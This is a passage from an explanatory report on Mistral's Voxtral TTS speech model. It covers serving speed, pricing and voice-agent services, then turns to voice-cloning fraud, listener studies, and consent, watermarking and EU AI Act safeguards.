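With 32 requests at once, the processor does 12 times as much work as with one, but the latency is almost eight times as long, at 552 milliseconds instead of 70. In the example above, this would raise the total delay to about 1.4 seconds and make speech generation the slowest part. A company that wants fast replies would have to run the processor below its full capacity.

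Mistral found that speech plays without gaps once it starts, even with 32 simultaneous requests. At that load, each ten seconds of speech takes about three seconds to generate.

Thirty-two requests can also serve more than 32 callers, since an agent spends much of each call listening. At an RTF of 0.302, they produce about 106 seconds of speech every second. If each agent speaks for half of its call, that is enough for roughly 200 calls, though a real system would need spare capacity for when many agents start speaking at once.

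Mistral used two methods to reach these speeds. One reduces the time spent launching operations on the processor. The flow-matching transformer runs 16 passes per frame, each made up of many small operations. Normally, a Python program launches these one by one, and the processor can spend much of its time waiting. Mistral instead uses an Nvidia feature called CUDA graphs to record the whole sequence when the server starts and then replay it with a single command.

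Each recording works only for a fixed number of requests, so Mistral makes several. If five requests arrive and there are recordings for four and eight, the server uses the one for eight, fills the three empty places with zeros and throws away their results. If there are more requests than the largest recording can handle, the server goes back to launching operations one by one.

With one user, this cut the latency from 133 to 70 milliseconds and the RTF from 0.258 to 0.103. An 80-millisecond frame therefore takes about 8 milliseconds to generate instead of 21. If this saving accounts for the whole reduction in latency, the server generates about five frames, or 0.4 seconds of speech, before it sends the first audio.

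The other method generates tokens and turns them into sound at the same time. Once a buffer holds enough frames, the server sends them to the codec's decoder while the backbone generates the next ones. Each chunk also includes some frames from the previous chunk, because the decoder relies on earlier frames and the voice could otherwise change abruptly where two chunks meet.

These measurements also help in assessing the conflicting figures from the launch, when some reports gave a latency of 90 milliseconds and a speed of six times real time. The AI directory There's An AI For That lists the 90-millisecond latency for a 500-character text, the same length as in Mistral's published test, so text length doesn't explain the difference.

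Network delay doesn't explain the difference either. Deepgram's *Text-to-speech latency* counts the network as a separate part of total latency, and an extra 20 milliseconds of network delay would raise the total from 70 to 90 milliseconds. But it would barely affect the generation speed over 40 seconds of audio, which fell from 9.7 to six times real time.

Mistral measured 70 milliseconds at 9.7 times real time with the recorded operations, and 133 milliseconds at 3.9 times without them. Both reported figures lie between these results. They most likely come from an earlier, partly optimised version of the software, but Mistral hasn't confirmed this, and a test on different hardware could have given similar numbers.

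### The price of a minute of speech

Speech companies often charge by the character, while call centres think in minutes. Mistral's results for one user imply how many characters the model speaks in a minute:

119.14 × 0.103 ≈ 12.3 characters per second of speech

12.3 × 60 ≈ 736 characters per minute

736 × $16 / 1,000,000 ≈ $0.012 per minute

The table applies the same speaking rate to other models, using the prices Artificial Analysis listed in August 2026. The price for Voxtral Mini TTS 3 comes from Mistral and dates from October.

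| Model | Price per million characters | Price per minute of speech |
|---|---|---|
| Voxtral Mini TTS 3 | $13 | 1.0 cent |
| OpenAI TTS-1 | $15 | 1.1 cents |
| Voxtral TTS | $16 | 1.2 cents |
| OpenAI TTS-1 HD | $30 | 2.2 cents |
| ElevenLabs Flash v2.5 | $50 | 3.7 cents |
| Eleven v3 | $100 | 7.4 cents |
| OpenAI GPT-Realtime-2 | $191.60 | 14.1 cents |

The list has no Deepgram model. GPT-Realtime-2 isn't directly comparable with the others, because a company that uses it for a whole conversation doesn't need separate models for transcription and reasoning.

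Voxtral TTS costs about a third as much as ElevenLabs' Flash v2.5 and a sixth as much as Eleven v3. Pierre Stock said at launch that its cost was "a fraction of anything else on the market", according to BusinessGhana, but OpenAI's TTS-1 costs slightly less, and by August Simba 3.2, the model that listeners ranked first, cost $10 per million characters.

### Agent services in late 2026

In March, Mistral sold the parts of a voice agent, and customers had to connect them themselves. In October, it launched Voxtral 3 and a software kit, built on LiveKit's software, that connects live transcription, a language model, tools and speech generation. Agents can answer phone calls or run in a web browser, and they can search the web, consult a company's documents or call the company's own functions. Customers can choose servers in the European Union or the United States.

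In Mistral's demonstration, an English-speaking patient with a French referral letter wants to book an appointment. She starts to give the wrong reference number, "4402", and corrects it to "4420 1187". The agent finds the letter, reads part of it aloud in French, explains it in English and books a slot. This is a good example of what an agent has to handle, but a prepared demonstration can't show how often it succeeds.

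The model that supports the fewest languages limits the kit's language coverage. Voxtral 3 transcribes live speech in 45 languages and dialects but generates speech in about 35, so an agent can understand some callers but not answer in their language.

DualMedia, a Paris web agency, points out that the kit expects audio at 48,000 samples a second, while telephones often use 8,000. Software can convert between the two rates, but it can't restore detail that the phone line has removed. Audio at 8,000 samples a second carries no frequencies above 4,000 hertz, where much of the difference between "s" and "f" lies. The agent's voice also loses detail on its way to the caller, so an agent that sounds good in a browser may be less convincing on the phone.

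Mistral charges $0.04 a minute for an agent that uses its Mistral Small 4 language model, and $0.08 for one with a larger model. Le Recul compares this with ElevenLabs, which charges $0.08 a minute for its pipeline. ElevenLabs also offers direct speech models for $0.08 a minute plus the cost of the language model. xAI's *Voice Agent API*, another service that takes in and produces audio, costs $0.05 a minute plus a charge for tool calls.

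DualMedia calculates the cost of 1,000 four-minute calls for a customer who buys Mistral's models separately. Live transcription costs $32 and generating 1,500 characters of speech per call adds $19.50, for a total of $51.50, excluding the language model. The same calls would cost $160 with Mistral's basic agent service, $200 with xAI's and $320 with ElevenLabs' pipeline. A company with its own engineers might save money by assembling the parts itself, but in either case it must also pay phone charges and connect the agent to its other systems.

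OpenAI sells TTS-1 for pipelines and GPT-Realtime-2 for direct conversation. Deepgram offers text-to-speech and live transcription that signals when a caller has finished speaking.

Price matters less if an agent makes expensive mistakes. DualMedia recommends limiting each tool to one narrow task, so that an agent with permission to read a calendar can't also change a customer's record. It also advises against letting an agent's first version confirm payments or cancellations without a person involved. These limits apply whichever company supplies the voice.

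### Evidence from real deployments

Mistral's model card for Voxtral TTS lists nine areas of use, including call centres, public services and cars, but doesn't name a company that uses the model in any of them. It also mentions a video demonstration of an agent that checks the identity of bank customers. No named business appears to have published results from using the model with its customers.

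Other developers have made the model easier to use. Agora's *Mistral* explains how to select Voxtral TTS as the voice of an agent on Agora's platform, and Anam has made its demonstration public. Both show that the model works with other companies' software, but neither reports how many calls an agent resolved, how often it transferred callers to a person or whether customers were satisfied.

Voxtral 3 is newer still. The day after the launch, DualMedia found no independent tests of its tool calls or long spoken answers. Artificial Analysis had by then measured the accuracy of two Voxtral 3 transcription models, but both are for recorded files, not live calls.

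## Impersonation and fraud with cloned voices

Criminals have used cloned voices since at least 2019, and listeners often mistake a good clone for the real person. No documented case of fraud or impersonation appears to involve Voxtral TTS. Only its hosted service can clone a voice, so the service and the downloadable model add to the risk in different ways.

### Five kinds of harm

In some scam calls, the victim hears what sounds like a relative in trouble and pays to help. Jennifer DeStefano of Arizona told a US Senate subcommittee in 2023 that she had heard her 15-year-old daughter crying on the phone while a man demanded a ransom. The daughter was safe, and nobody has publicly established that software produced the voice.

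Fraudsters who pose as executives rely on employees' readiness to follow orders. In 2019 The Wall Street Journal reported that the head of a British energy company had transferred €220,000 after a call from someone who sounded like his boss at the German parent company. The company's insurer said the caller had used AI to imitate the boss.

Some banks identify customers by their voices, and a cloned voice can pass this check without deceiving any human. In 2023, Motherboard journalist Joseph Cox used a clone of his own voice to get into his Lloyds Bank account. A criminal could use the same method to reach someone else's savings and personal data.

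False recordings of public figures can mislead many people at once. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) describes a January 2024 call in which a fake of President Biden's voice told thousands of Democratic voters not to vote in New Hampshire's primary. A magician had made the recording with ElevenLabs for $150. Regulators fined Steven Kramer, the political consultant behind the call, $6 million, and the telephone company $1 million. A jury later acquitted Kramer of the criminal charges. Fake recordings can also target people who aren't famous, such as a school principal whose case the Associated Press reported in 2024.

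Unlicensed use of a performer's voice harms the performer even if every listener knows the recording is synthetic, because the performer loses work and control over what the voice is used to say. The voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage sued the speech company Lovo in 2024, alleging that it had sold clones of their voices without permission. Lovo has contested the claims. *When voices can be cloned*, a study of singers, points out that copying a singer's timbre doesn't necessarily reproduce their phrasing or expressive timing. But a clone could take routine jobs from a performer even if it couldn't match their best work.

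### What the fraud figures count

No US agency reports fraud with cloned voices separately in its headline figures. The table gives the closest figures for 2025. The first four rows come from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center. The last three come from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency.

| Category | Reports | Losses | Includes |
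|---|---|---|---|
| All internet crime | 1,008,597 | $20.9 billion | Every complaint |
| AI-related crime | 22,364 | $893 million | Any complaint that refers to AI |
| Business email compromise involving AI | 135 | $30 million | AI-written emails as well as cloned voices |
| "Distress" scams | Not published | Over $5 million | Callers posing as a loved one in trouble |
| All fraud | 3 million | $15.9 billion | Every fraud report |
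| Imposter scams | Over 1 million | $3.5 billion | Texts, emails and calls of every kind |
| Government imposters | Not listed here | About $920 million | Part of the imposter total |

The two agencies' totals overlap, because the FTC's database includes complaints made to the FBI.

Distress scams, which the FBI describes as using voice cloning, are the closest measure of fraud that clones relatives' voices. They account for about 0.6% of the losses in AI-related complaints. Investment scams account for 71%, but criminals also use AI in those scams to write messages and make fake videos of celebrities.

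The $5 million figure could be too high or too low. Scammers posed as grandchildren long before voice cloning existed, and a sobbing stranger on a poor line can sound like a relative, so some victims may blame AI for a human impersonation. Others may never suspect a clone. The FBI says many victims of investment scams don't realise how far AI may be involved.

Many victims also never complain. The FTC's *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026) cites a study in which only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. If victims of distress scams complained at the same rate, and those who didn't complain lost similar amounts, the true loss would be about $100 million.

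The figures don't yet show a trend either. The FBI lists no AI-related figures for older victims in 2023 or 2024 because it didn't record the category then. In the FTC's longer series, reported losses to imposter scams have nearly tripled since 2020. But in 2025 they grew more slowly than losses to fraud as a whole, by almost 20% compared with about 25%.

The FTC (2026) attributes a 40% rise in reports of government imposters in 2025 partly to text messages about unpaid road tolls. Text messages, which require no voice, were also the most common way for fraudsters to make contact.

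European police describe the use of synthetic speech in fraud more than they measure it. Europol, the EU's police agency, has warned that voice cloning enables new forms of fraud, extortion and identity theft (Fortune, 2025). Its cybercrime report, *IOCTA 2026* (2026), gives examples such as AI-assisted impersonation of bank helpdesks and police officers. It also describes voice bots that talk to large numbers of potential victims and pass the promising ones to human fraudsters, a task that doesn't require imitating a particular person's voice.

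### How often listeners accept a clone

Two large studies asked listeners whether two recordings came from the same person. Barrington and colleagues used the voices of 220 Americans and cloned each one from two recordings with ElevenLabs' instant cloning service. The 304 listeners didn't know that some of the voices were synthetic.

For *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) used interviews and podcasts with 100 American celebrities and made the voice clones with Cartesia's Sonic 3. They collected 124,876 judgements from 1,290 listeners. About 4,000 of the judgements were on pairs of a real recording and a clone of the same speaker.

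The table shows how often listeners answered "same person". The first column of results gives the figure for the median listener, and the second gives the average over all pairs.

| What listeners heard | Barrington and colleagues | Tang and Groh |
|---|---|---|
| Two real recordings of one person | 100% | 69% |
| A real recording and a clone of that person | 83% | 59% |
| Real recordings of two different people | 11% | 26% |

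The 59% for Cartesia's clones looks much less alarming than the 83% for ElevenLabs', but listeners in that study also failed to match many genuine recordings. A celebrity can sound quite different in two interviews with different microphones and moods. A fairer measure is how far a clone gets from the score for a stranger to the score for the real person:

(83.3 − 11.1) / (100 − 11.1) ≈ 0.81

(59 − 26) / (69 − 26) ≈ 0.77

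By this rough measure, the clones in both studies got about four-fifths of the way, but results varied between clones. In the celebrity study, 26% of the clone pairs were rejected by a majority of listeners, and another 16% got a tied vote.

Barrington and colleagues also tested whether people can detect synthetic speech, which is a different task from recognising a speaker. They played single clips to another 300 listeners, who knew that some of the clips were AI-generated. The listeners correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They did better with longer clips.

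Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, tested 40 real voices and ElevenLabs clones of them on 50 British listeners. The clones could sound as real as the human voices, but not more so. This is weak evidence about clones made from very short samples, since each clone in the study came from about four minutes of speech, 80 times Mistral's three-second minimum. The researchers also removed breaths and hesitations from all the recordings, which took away some clues listeners might otherwise use.

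Fraud often doesn't require a clone. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) had people and generic AI voices read the openings of four scam calls, such as a warning from a bank. The 22 participants correctly labelled only 37.5% of the clips as human or AI, and most of them took six of the eight AI clips for human. The exact score means little because there were so few participants and only two human readers, whom the participants may have found unusually robotic. But the study gives some evidence that a preset voice can pass as human in a scam call.

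Warnings and practice may not help much. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) concludes that people can't reliably detect synthetic speech unaided. It also describes a study in which telling people beforehand that they might hear synthetic speech affected the results, but fraud victims don't get that warning. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed listeners' brain responses to synthetic voices but didn't make listeners better at identifying them.

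Laboratory results don't directly predict how often a scam will succeed. A parent knows their child's voice much better than a volunteer knows a stranger's, and may notice an unfamiliar phrase. But the parent can't replay the call or compare it with a real recording, a telephone line removes some of the detail that might expose a clone, and fear makes careful listening harder. The studies show that a cloned voice can be good enough to deceive people, but a scam's success also depends on the story and the pressure put on the victim.

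### The case that Voxtral TTS increases fraud

The argument has five steps:

1. A few seconds of someone's speech are enough to clone their voice.
2. Listeners take the clone for the real person.
3. Anyone can run a copy of the model without supervision.
4. Fraudulent calls become cheaper to make.
5. Criminals make more of them, and losses grow.

Mistral says its hosted service needs at least two or three seconds of audio to clone a voice, though it hasn't published how much the quality drops at that length. Criminals already sell kits that clone voices from as little as 10 seconds of audio, according to Help Net Security's *Global fraud losses climb to $442 billion*, which summarises a report by the international police organisation Interpol. The shorter minimum makes little difference in practice, because anyone with three seconds of speech in a public video probably has ten.

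Voxtral's clones are probably convincing too, but nobody has published a test of how often listeners mistake one for the real speaker. In its launch announcement, Mistral asks readers whether they can tell a recording of an employee from a synthetic version, but it doesn't report how many could. In Mistral's cloning test, listeners mostly preferred Voxtral's clones to those of ElevenLabs' Flash v2.5, based partly on resemblance to the speaker. ElevenLabs' instant clones convinced most listeners in the study by Barrington and colleagues, so Voxtral's would likely do about as well. The comparison is indirect, because the two tests used different speakers and may have used different ElevenLabs models.

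The claim about unsupervised copies is the part of the argument that fits this model worst. A downloaded copy runs beyond Mistral's control but accepts only preset voices, because Mistral left the encoder out of the release. The hosted service can clone voices, but every request goes through Mistral's servers, where the company could in principle detect abuse or close an account. The public release therefore does not allow unsupervised cloning, though a leaked encoder would make it possible.

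A criminal could still use the downloaded model to pose as someone whose voice the victim doesn't know, such as a bank employee or a tax official. The study of scam calls by Bhatti and colleagues suggests that generic voices can work for this kind of scam. The model's preset voices cover nine languages. The non-commercial licence is unlikely to deter someone already planning a crime.

Costs do fall, but from a level that was already very low. The fake Biden call lasted 40 seconds. At Mistral's March price, that much speech costs:

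40 × 12.3 characters × $16 / 1,000,000 ≈ $0.008

That is less than a cent. Barrington and colleagues report that ElevenLabs offered instant cloning for as little as $5 a month, so the price of a cloned voice was hardly an obstacle before. A fraudster also has to find victims, keep them talking and move the money without being caught.

Cheap speech matters more when it replaces human callers. At the same rate, an hour of continuous speech from Voxtral TTS costs about 70 cents, far less than most callers earn in an hour, although a bot also needs transcription and a language model. The voice bots Europol describes save labour this way, but many speech models besides Voxtral TTS could generate their voices.

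INTERPOL (2026) reports that AI-enhanced fraud is 4.5 times as profitable as traditional methods. This supports the idea that AI gives criminals a reason to commit more fraud, but the figure covers much more than voice cloning. The most organised groups may also be the first to adopt AI, so some of the extra profit may come from their organisation.

Cheaper calls could plausibly lead to greater losses, but this is untested for Voxtral TTS. All the annual figures above are for 2025, before Mistral released the model in March 2026. Even the 2026 figures will be of limited use unless agencies start recording which cases involved a cloned voice and, where possible, which software produced it.

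### Whether one more model makes a difference

The main reply is that criminals already had other tools. A release adds risk only to the extent that it leads to fraud that would not have happened otherwise. If someone would have made the same call with another model, Voxtral TTS adds no risk.

By March 2026, Voxtral had good substitutes for voice cloning. ElevenLabs had offered cloning as a hosted service for years, and in January Alibaba had released Qwen3-TTS, a downloadable model that can clone voices. A criminal who wanted to avoid supervision would have had little reason to choose the Voxtral download, which can't clone.

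Critics of this reply can point out that every release adds something, such as better quality, another language or an easier interface. Voxtral TTS does so to different degrees:

- **Quality.** Mistral's listeners clearly preferred its clones to Flash v2.5's in several languages. The gain was large in Hindi and absent in Dutch.
- **Languages.** Qwen3-TTS doesn't officially support Dutch, Hindi or Arabic, so the Voxtral download gives people natural-sounding preset voices in languages that this rival lacks. For hosted cloning the languages weren't new, since Mistral could compare its clones with ElevenLabs' in all nine.
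- **Ease.** Customers can record a voice directly in Mistral Studio, the company's website for trying out its models. That is convenient, but Qwen3-TTS already had a free browser demonstration with a similar function.

With better Hindi and Arabic voice clones, scams that sounded foreign or robotic to speakers of those languages could become believable. English speakers were already exposed to convincing clones.

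Small increases in access to voice cloning can also add up. In January 2023, cloning a voice from three seconds of speech was a research result at Microsoft. Three years later, people could do it in a web browser. Many companies contributed to that change, and each could have said its own release made little difference. Each new hosted service also gives criminals another place to try, so the company with the weakest checks can undermine the others' efforts.

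Whether this counts against Voxtral TTS depends on whether one judges a release by itself or as part of the series. Under either view, the downloadable model adds almost no cloning risk, and its preset voices add a little to what other free models offer. The hosted service adds more risk, mainly outside English, and how much depends on what Mistral does to stop abuse.

### Concerns about Voxtral TTS by name

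Few published concerns are about this model specifically. On 27 March, Machine Herald (2026), a news site with articles written by AI, said that the model's cloning feature raised questions about misuse and that Mistral hadn't detailed any safeguards in the open-weight release. This concern applies more to Mistral's hosted service, because the downloadable model can't clone a voice that a user supplies. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, argues in *Mistral AI Terms of Service* that victims of fraud committed with Mistral's cloning tools would have no recourse against the company, but neither site describes an actual victim.

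The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that nobody has misused the model. Victims can't tell which software produced a voice by listening to it, and the public fraud statistics don't list the software. The origin of the fake Biden call became known partly because the man who made the recording spoke to reporters, which most fraudsters don't do.

### Asking bank customers who they are

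Mistral's model card lists financial services among the uses of Voxtral TTS and mentions a video demonstration of "banking KYC voice agents". KYC stands for "know your customer", the checks banks use to verify their customers' identities. One sample text in the launch announcement includes the question "Can you confirm your full name and date of birth?"

In this role the model supplies the voice that asks the questions, and other software has to check the answers. A fraudster posing as a bank asks for the same details. According to the FTC, people lost more to bank impersonators in 2025 than to any other kind of business impersonator. If real banks routinely use synthetic voices for identity checks, a synthetic voice will no longer give customers a reason to hang up.

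Cloning creates a separate problem for banks that recognise customers by voice. Tang and Groh argue that a typical speaker-recognition system would probably accept clones, including some that human listeners would hear as a different person. These systems learn to match recordings to speakers, and a clone imitates the features they use.

Mistral's own results give some reason for concern about automatic voice checks. Its speaker-similarity scores come from a network built for checking identity, and Voxtral's clones scored far higher than ElevenLabs'. The scores are less direct evidence about whether clones would fool human listeners. A Voxtral clone might still fail a bank's voice check, because banks use different systems, set their own thresholds and may also test for synthetic speech. A bank can avoid relying on the voice by asking the customer to approve the request in its app.

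## Safeguards, consent and the law

Mistral forbids customers to clone a voice without the speaker's explicit consent, but it does not describe any check that the speaker has agreed. European Union law now requires companies to mark synthetic audio so that software can recognise it, and to tell callers when they are talking to an AI system.

### Mistral's rules and where they apply

In the documentation for saved voices, Mistral bars customers from impersonating others, cloning voices "without explicit consent" and committing fraud. Customers must also disclose AI-generated content where the law requires it. Mistral disclaims all liability for those who break these rules.

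Mistral's *Usage Policy* (2025) bans impersonation too, as a form of fraud. Mistral can suspend or close an offender's account and, where appropriate, report the offender to the authorities. But the policy covers only products on Mistral's own platform. It excludes products on a customer's or partner's servers. It also excludes Mistral's "open-source AI models", which presumably means all its public downloads.

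Mistral has revised the policy since then. ConductAtlas' *Mistral AI Usage Policy* quotes the same ban on impersonation from a version dated 11 June 2026. ConductAtlas' *Privacy Violation Prohibition* quotes a May version that also bans using someone's voice without their prior consent. The May wording is less certain, because ConductAtlas has since withdrawn some of the policy clauses it had published.

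Separate terms cover customers who run Mistral's products on their own servers. The current version (Mistral, 2026) took effect on 25 March, about when Mistral released Voxtral TTS, and repeats the ban on cloning without explicit consent. Mistral can audit these customers once a year, with ten business days' notice, and order them to destroy unauthorised copies. Customers must also immediately report any suspected leak of the weights, which would matter if Mistral had given them the encoder.

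| How someone uses the model | Mistral's consent rule | What Mistral can do |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | Explicit consent | Suspend or close the account |
| Own servers, under contract | Explicit consent | Audit the customer, order the destruction of unauthorised copies |
| Public download | None specific to voices | Enforce the licence |

Mistral tells people who download the model that they are responsible for obeying the law and avoiding misuse, and forbids them to violate other people's rights. These users have no account that Mistral could close if they ignore these rules.

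### Withholding the encoder

Whatever Mistral's reason for leaving the encoder out of the download, the omission is its strongest documented safeguard because, unlike a written rule, it doesn't depend on the user's honesty.

Withholding the encoder doesn't prevent misuse of preset voices or rival models. It would also fail permanently if a working encoder became public, because Mistral couldn't recall the copies. By contrast, Mistral can add a check to its hosted service at any time.

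The measure also blocks legitimate uses. A university can't use the download to study how well the model copies accents, and a person losing their voice to illness can't use it to preserve that voice at home.

### Checking the speaker's consent

The weakest consent check is a box that customers tick to declare that they have permission. It may deter careless users and gives the company grounds to close an account, but it doesn't stop a fraudster from lying.

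A stronger check asks the speaker to take part:

1. The service displays a sentence that the user couldn't have known in advance.
2. The speaker reads it aloud within a short time.
3. A transcription model checks the words.
4. Another model compares the voice with the sample that the customer wants to clone.

Someone who has only a clip from a public video would usually fail this check. But a synthetic voice might pass, and a strict similarity threshold would reject some genuine speakers who have a cold or a poor microphone. The check also can't show whether the speaker felt free to refuse or understood how the customer would use the clone.

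Mistral doesn't document any requirement for a declaration or recording of the speaker's consent. Its API reference lists a name as the only required field for creating a voice. Customers can add a sample, languages, gender, age and tags, but there is no field for a statement or recording of consent. In its launch announcement, Mistral invites Studio users to "record your own" voice and mentions no check on who is speaking. The website may still show a declaration to tick, and Mistral may review accounts in ways it doesn't publish.

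Mistral requires 30 minutes of audio for Pro Voice, which is a modest obstacle to covert cloning. Few private people have that much clear speech online, but politicians and podcast hosts do.

Consumer Reports, a US consumer organisation, published an assessment of six voice-cloning companies in March 2025. Its researchers easily cloned a voice from public audio with four of them: ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo. These companies only asked users to declare that they had the right to clone the voice. The other two, Descript and Resemble AI, had technical measures that made unauthorised cloning harder.

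After the assessment, Meta bought PlayHT's parent company in July 2025, and OpenAI introduced custom voices for selected business customers late that year. OpenAI requires a voice sample and a recording of the speaker reading a set consent statement. Mistral, which entered the market a year after the assessment, has a written rule like those of the four weaker services but no documented technical check.

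ElevenLabs uses both approaches. For instant cloning, which needs only a short sample, it has relied on the customer's declaration. For professional clones, which need much more audio, it asks the speaker to read a text aloud and compares that voice with the one in the samples. An instant clone is probably enough for a fraudster, so the stricter check applies to the product that is less useful for fraud.

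| Safeguard | Mistral | ElevenLabs | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to cloning | Customers of the hosted service | Paying subscribers | Approved customers |
| Consent | Written rule | Declaration for instant clones, voice check for professional ones | Recorded statement |
| Famous voices | No block announced | Blocks some well-known people | Reviews customers before giving access |
| Identifying its own audio | No watermark announced | Public detection tool | Watermark in its 2024 voice-cloning trial |

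### Blocking famous voices

A service can keep voice profiles of politicians and celebrities, compare each new sample with them, and block cloning if the similarity is above a chosen threshold. ElevenLabs introduced such a block for political candidates before the 2024 US election and calls the protected voices "no-go voices".

If the threshold is too low, the service rejects ordinary people who happen to sound like a president, and if it is too high, the service accepts noisy or unusual recordings of the president.

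This safeguard could have stopped someone from making the fake Biden call with the same service. It can't protect a grandchild or a company's finance director, because the service has no profiles of them. Covering everyone would require a huge database of voice profiles, which would itself be a privacy risk.

Mistral has not announced any block on cloning well-known people's voices in its public service. It cloned well-known speakers for its listening test, but it could have done so outside that service, so the test doesn't show whether customers could do the same.

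### Watermarks and other marks

An audio watermark is a pattern of tiny changes to the sound that listeners can't hear but a matching detector can find. Some watermarks also carry a short number, which could identify the company or the account that generated the audio.

With 16 bits, a watermark can carry 2¹⁶, or 65,536, different numbers. Suppose a platform checks a million unmarked clips for one particular number, and the detector reads random bits from each. About 15 clips would match by chance:

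1,000,000 / 65,536 ≈ 15

A longer number reduces such false matches, but it is harder to hide in a short clip.

The watermark has to survive later changes to the audio. Phone lines cut off the higher frequencies, and messaging apps compress recordings. In *SoK: How Robust is Audio Watermarking in Generative AI Models?*, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested nine watermarking methods against 22 kinds of alteration and found that none survived them all.

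Metadata is a simpler kind of mark. A service can attach a signed note to an audio file, stating which software made the file and when. The signature reveals tampering, but the note is lost if someone re-records the sound, and phone calls don't carry it.

A service can also keep logs of each request, or fingerprints, which are compact descriptions of everything it generates. Either would let Mistral check whether a suspicious recording came from its servers. But stored API data has a 30-day limit, so a victim who reports a call two months later might be too late.

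Mistral mentions no watermark in its launch announcement or in the description published with the download. It could train the codec's decoder to add one, since all the model's speech passes through that component. Watermarking would then be built into the public files rather than a separate step that users could switch off. A skilled user could still modify the decoder, and a watermark added now wouldn't affect copies people have already downloaded.

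Even a perfect watermark does little for a person answering a scam call, because their phone has no detector. It is more useful to a social network deciding whether to label a clip, or to investigators trying to trace one. A missing watermark doesn't prove that a clip is real, because the audio could come from a model that doesn't add one.

### Detecting synthetic speech

Detection software looks for traces of synthesis without relying on a watermark. Developers train it on real and synthetic recordings, and it then scores each new recording. It can fail when a new speech model leaves different traces from the ones in the training data.

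*Deepfake-Eval-2024*, by Chandra and colleagues (2025), tests detectors on fakes that circulated online in 2024. Open-source audio detectors scored 48% lower at separating these fakes from real recordings than they had on older test collections. Commercial detectors did better but fell short of the roughly 90% accuracy the researchers estimated for human forensic analysts.

High accuracy may not be enough when clones are rare. Suppose a bank receives 100,000 calls, of which 10 use a clone. A detector that catches 90% of clones and wrongly flags 1% of genuine callers would give:

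- 9 correct alarms
- about 1,000 false alarms

Fewer than one alarm in 100 would be correct. The bank could respond to an alarm by asking for another proof of identity, but it would be unreasonable to refuse service to everyone the detector flags.

No published test appears to cover Voxtral TTS specifically. Researchers can generate as many samples as they need with the downloadable version, but only in the preset voices.

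### Calling back and passphrases

Someone who receives a suspicious call can hang up and dial a number they already have for the supposed caller. This works however good the clone is, because cloning a person's voice doesn't give a fraudster access to that person's phone. In the British energy company case, the manager could have exposed the fake executive by calling his boss at the usual number before sending the money.

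Calling the number on the screen is less safe because callers can fake it. The real person may also not answer, and a frightened parent could think this confirms the kidnapper's story.

Families can also agree on a secret word, as the FBI recommended in December 2024. The word shouldn't be one that appears on social media, such as a pet's name. People may still forget it under stress, or a caller may trick them into revealing it. Companies can require two people to approve any unusual payment, which reduces the pressure on the employee who takes the call.

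These habits don't depend on cooperation from Mistral or any other speech company, and better voice cloning doesn't weaken them. Their weakness is that people have to remember these habits just when a fraudster is trying hardest to rush them.

### The EU rules now in force

The EU's AI Act distinguishes between providers, which develop an AI system and offer it or put it into use under their own name, and deployers, which use a system in their professional activities. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) set out four duties in Article 50 of the Act:

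| Duty | Who has it | Example with synthetic speech |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people they are interacting with AI | Provider | A support agent identifies itself at the start of a call |
| Mark synthetic content so that software can detect it | Provider | A speech service adds a watermark |
| Tell people about emotion recognition | Deployer | A call centre discloses that software judges callers' moods |
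| Disclose deepfakes | Deployer | An advertiser labels a clone of a celebrity's voice |

The duties have applied since 2 August 2026, but a later law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the marking duty to 2 December (Paul, Weiss, *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content*). This grace period was for systems already on the EU market before 2 August (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Companies that don't mark their output can now be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

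The two Voxtral speech models therefore fall on different sides of the August date. If Mistral's hosted service counts as an AI system under Article 50, Mistral had until 2 December to mark the March model's output, but had to mark Voxtral 3's from its launch on 20 October. Mistral may already mark the output without advertising it, but customers have good reason to ask whether it does.

The law requires the technical solution to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible, but doesn't prescribe a particular watermark. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* gives companies a voluntary way to comply, and covers audio. According to the law firm PLMJ, the code's methods include signed metadata and a watermark that is hard to remove. Fingerprints and logs don't meet the requirements on their own.

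The duty to identify an AI agent applies to preset voices as well as clones. The European Commission gives customer-support voice assistants as an example, and wants agents to disclose whom they act for. Mistral's sample support reply from March opens with "Thank you for contacting support" and doesn't mention AI. If a call in the EU began with that reply today, it would need a disclosure unless the voice were obviously artificial, which would be hard to argue for a company that advertises how human its voices sound.

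The deployer duties do not apply to private individuals acting in a purely personal capacity. The Commission's examples include someone who posts deepfakes on social media, though other laws may still apply. Even in these cases, the company behind the software must mark the content.

A separate ban took effect on 2 December. It covers systems that generate realistic sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without their explicit consent, and Jarovsky notes that this includes audio. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of turnover.

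### Whether the rules cover the downloadable model

Open-source AI systems have no general exemption from Article 50. A company that offers a finished voice app has to mark the app's output even if it publishes the code and weights.

Article 50 applies to systems, whereas a set of weights is only one component. According to the European Commission, providers of free and open-source components, including models, don't have Article 50's duties unless the component is itself a system. It is doubtful that this exemption covers Voxtral, because its licence is non-commercial and the law describes free and open-source releases as ones that users can freely use, modify and redistribute.

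Mistral probably doesn't need the exemption. The Commission places generative models outside Article 50 and only encourages their developers to build marks into them. On this reading, Mistral can publish unmarked weights, and whoever turns them into a speech service bears the duty. Mistral would still be responsible for any finished demonstration or app that it offers.

As a result, a developer may receive a model without a mark and have to add one. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle how far the duty extends.

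### United States law

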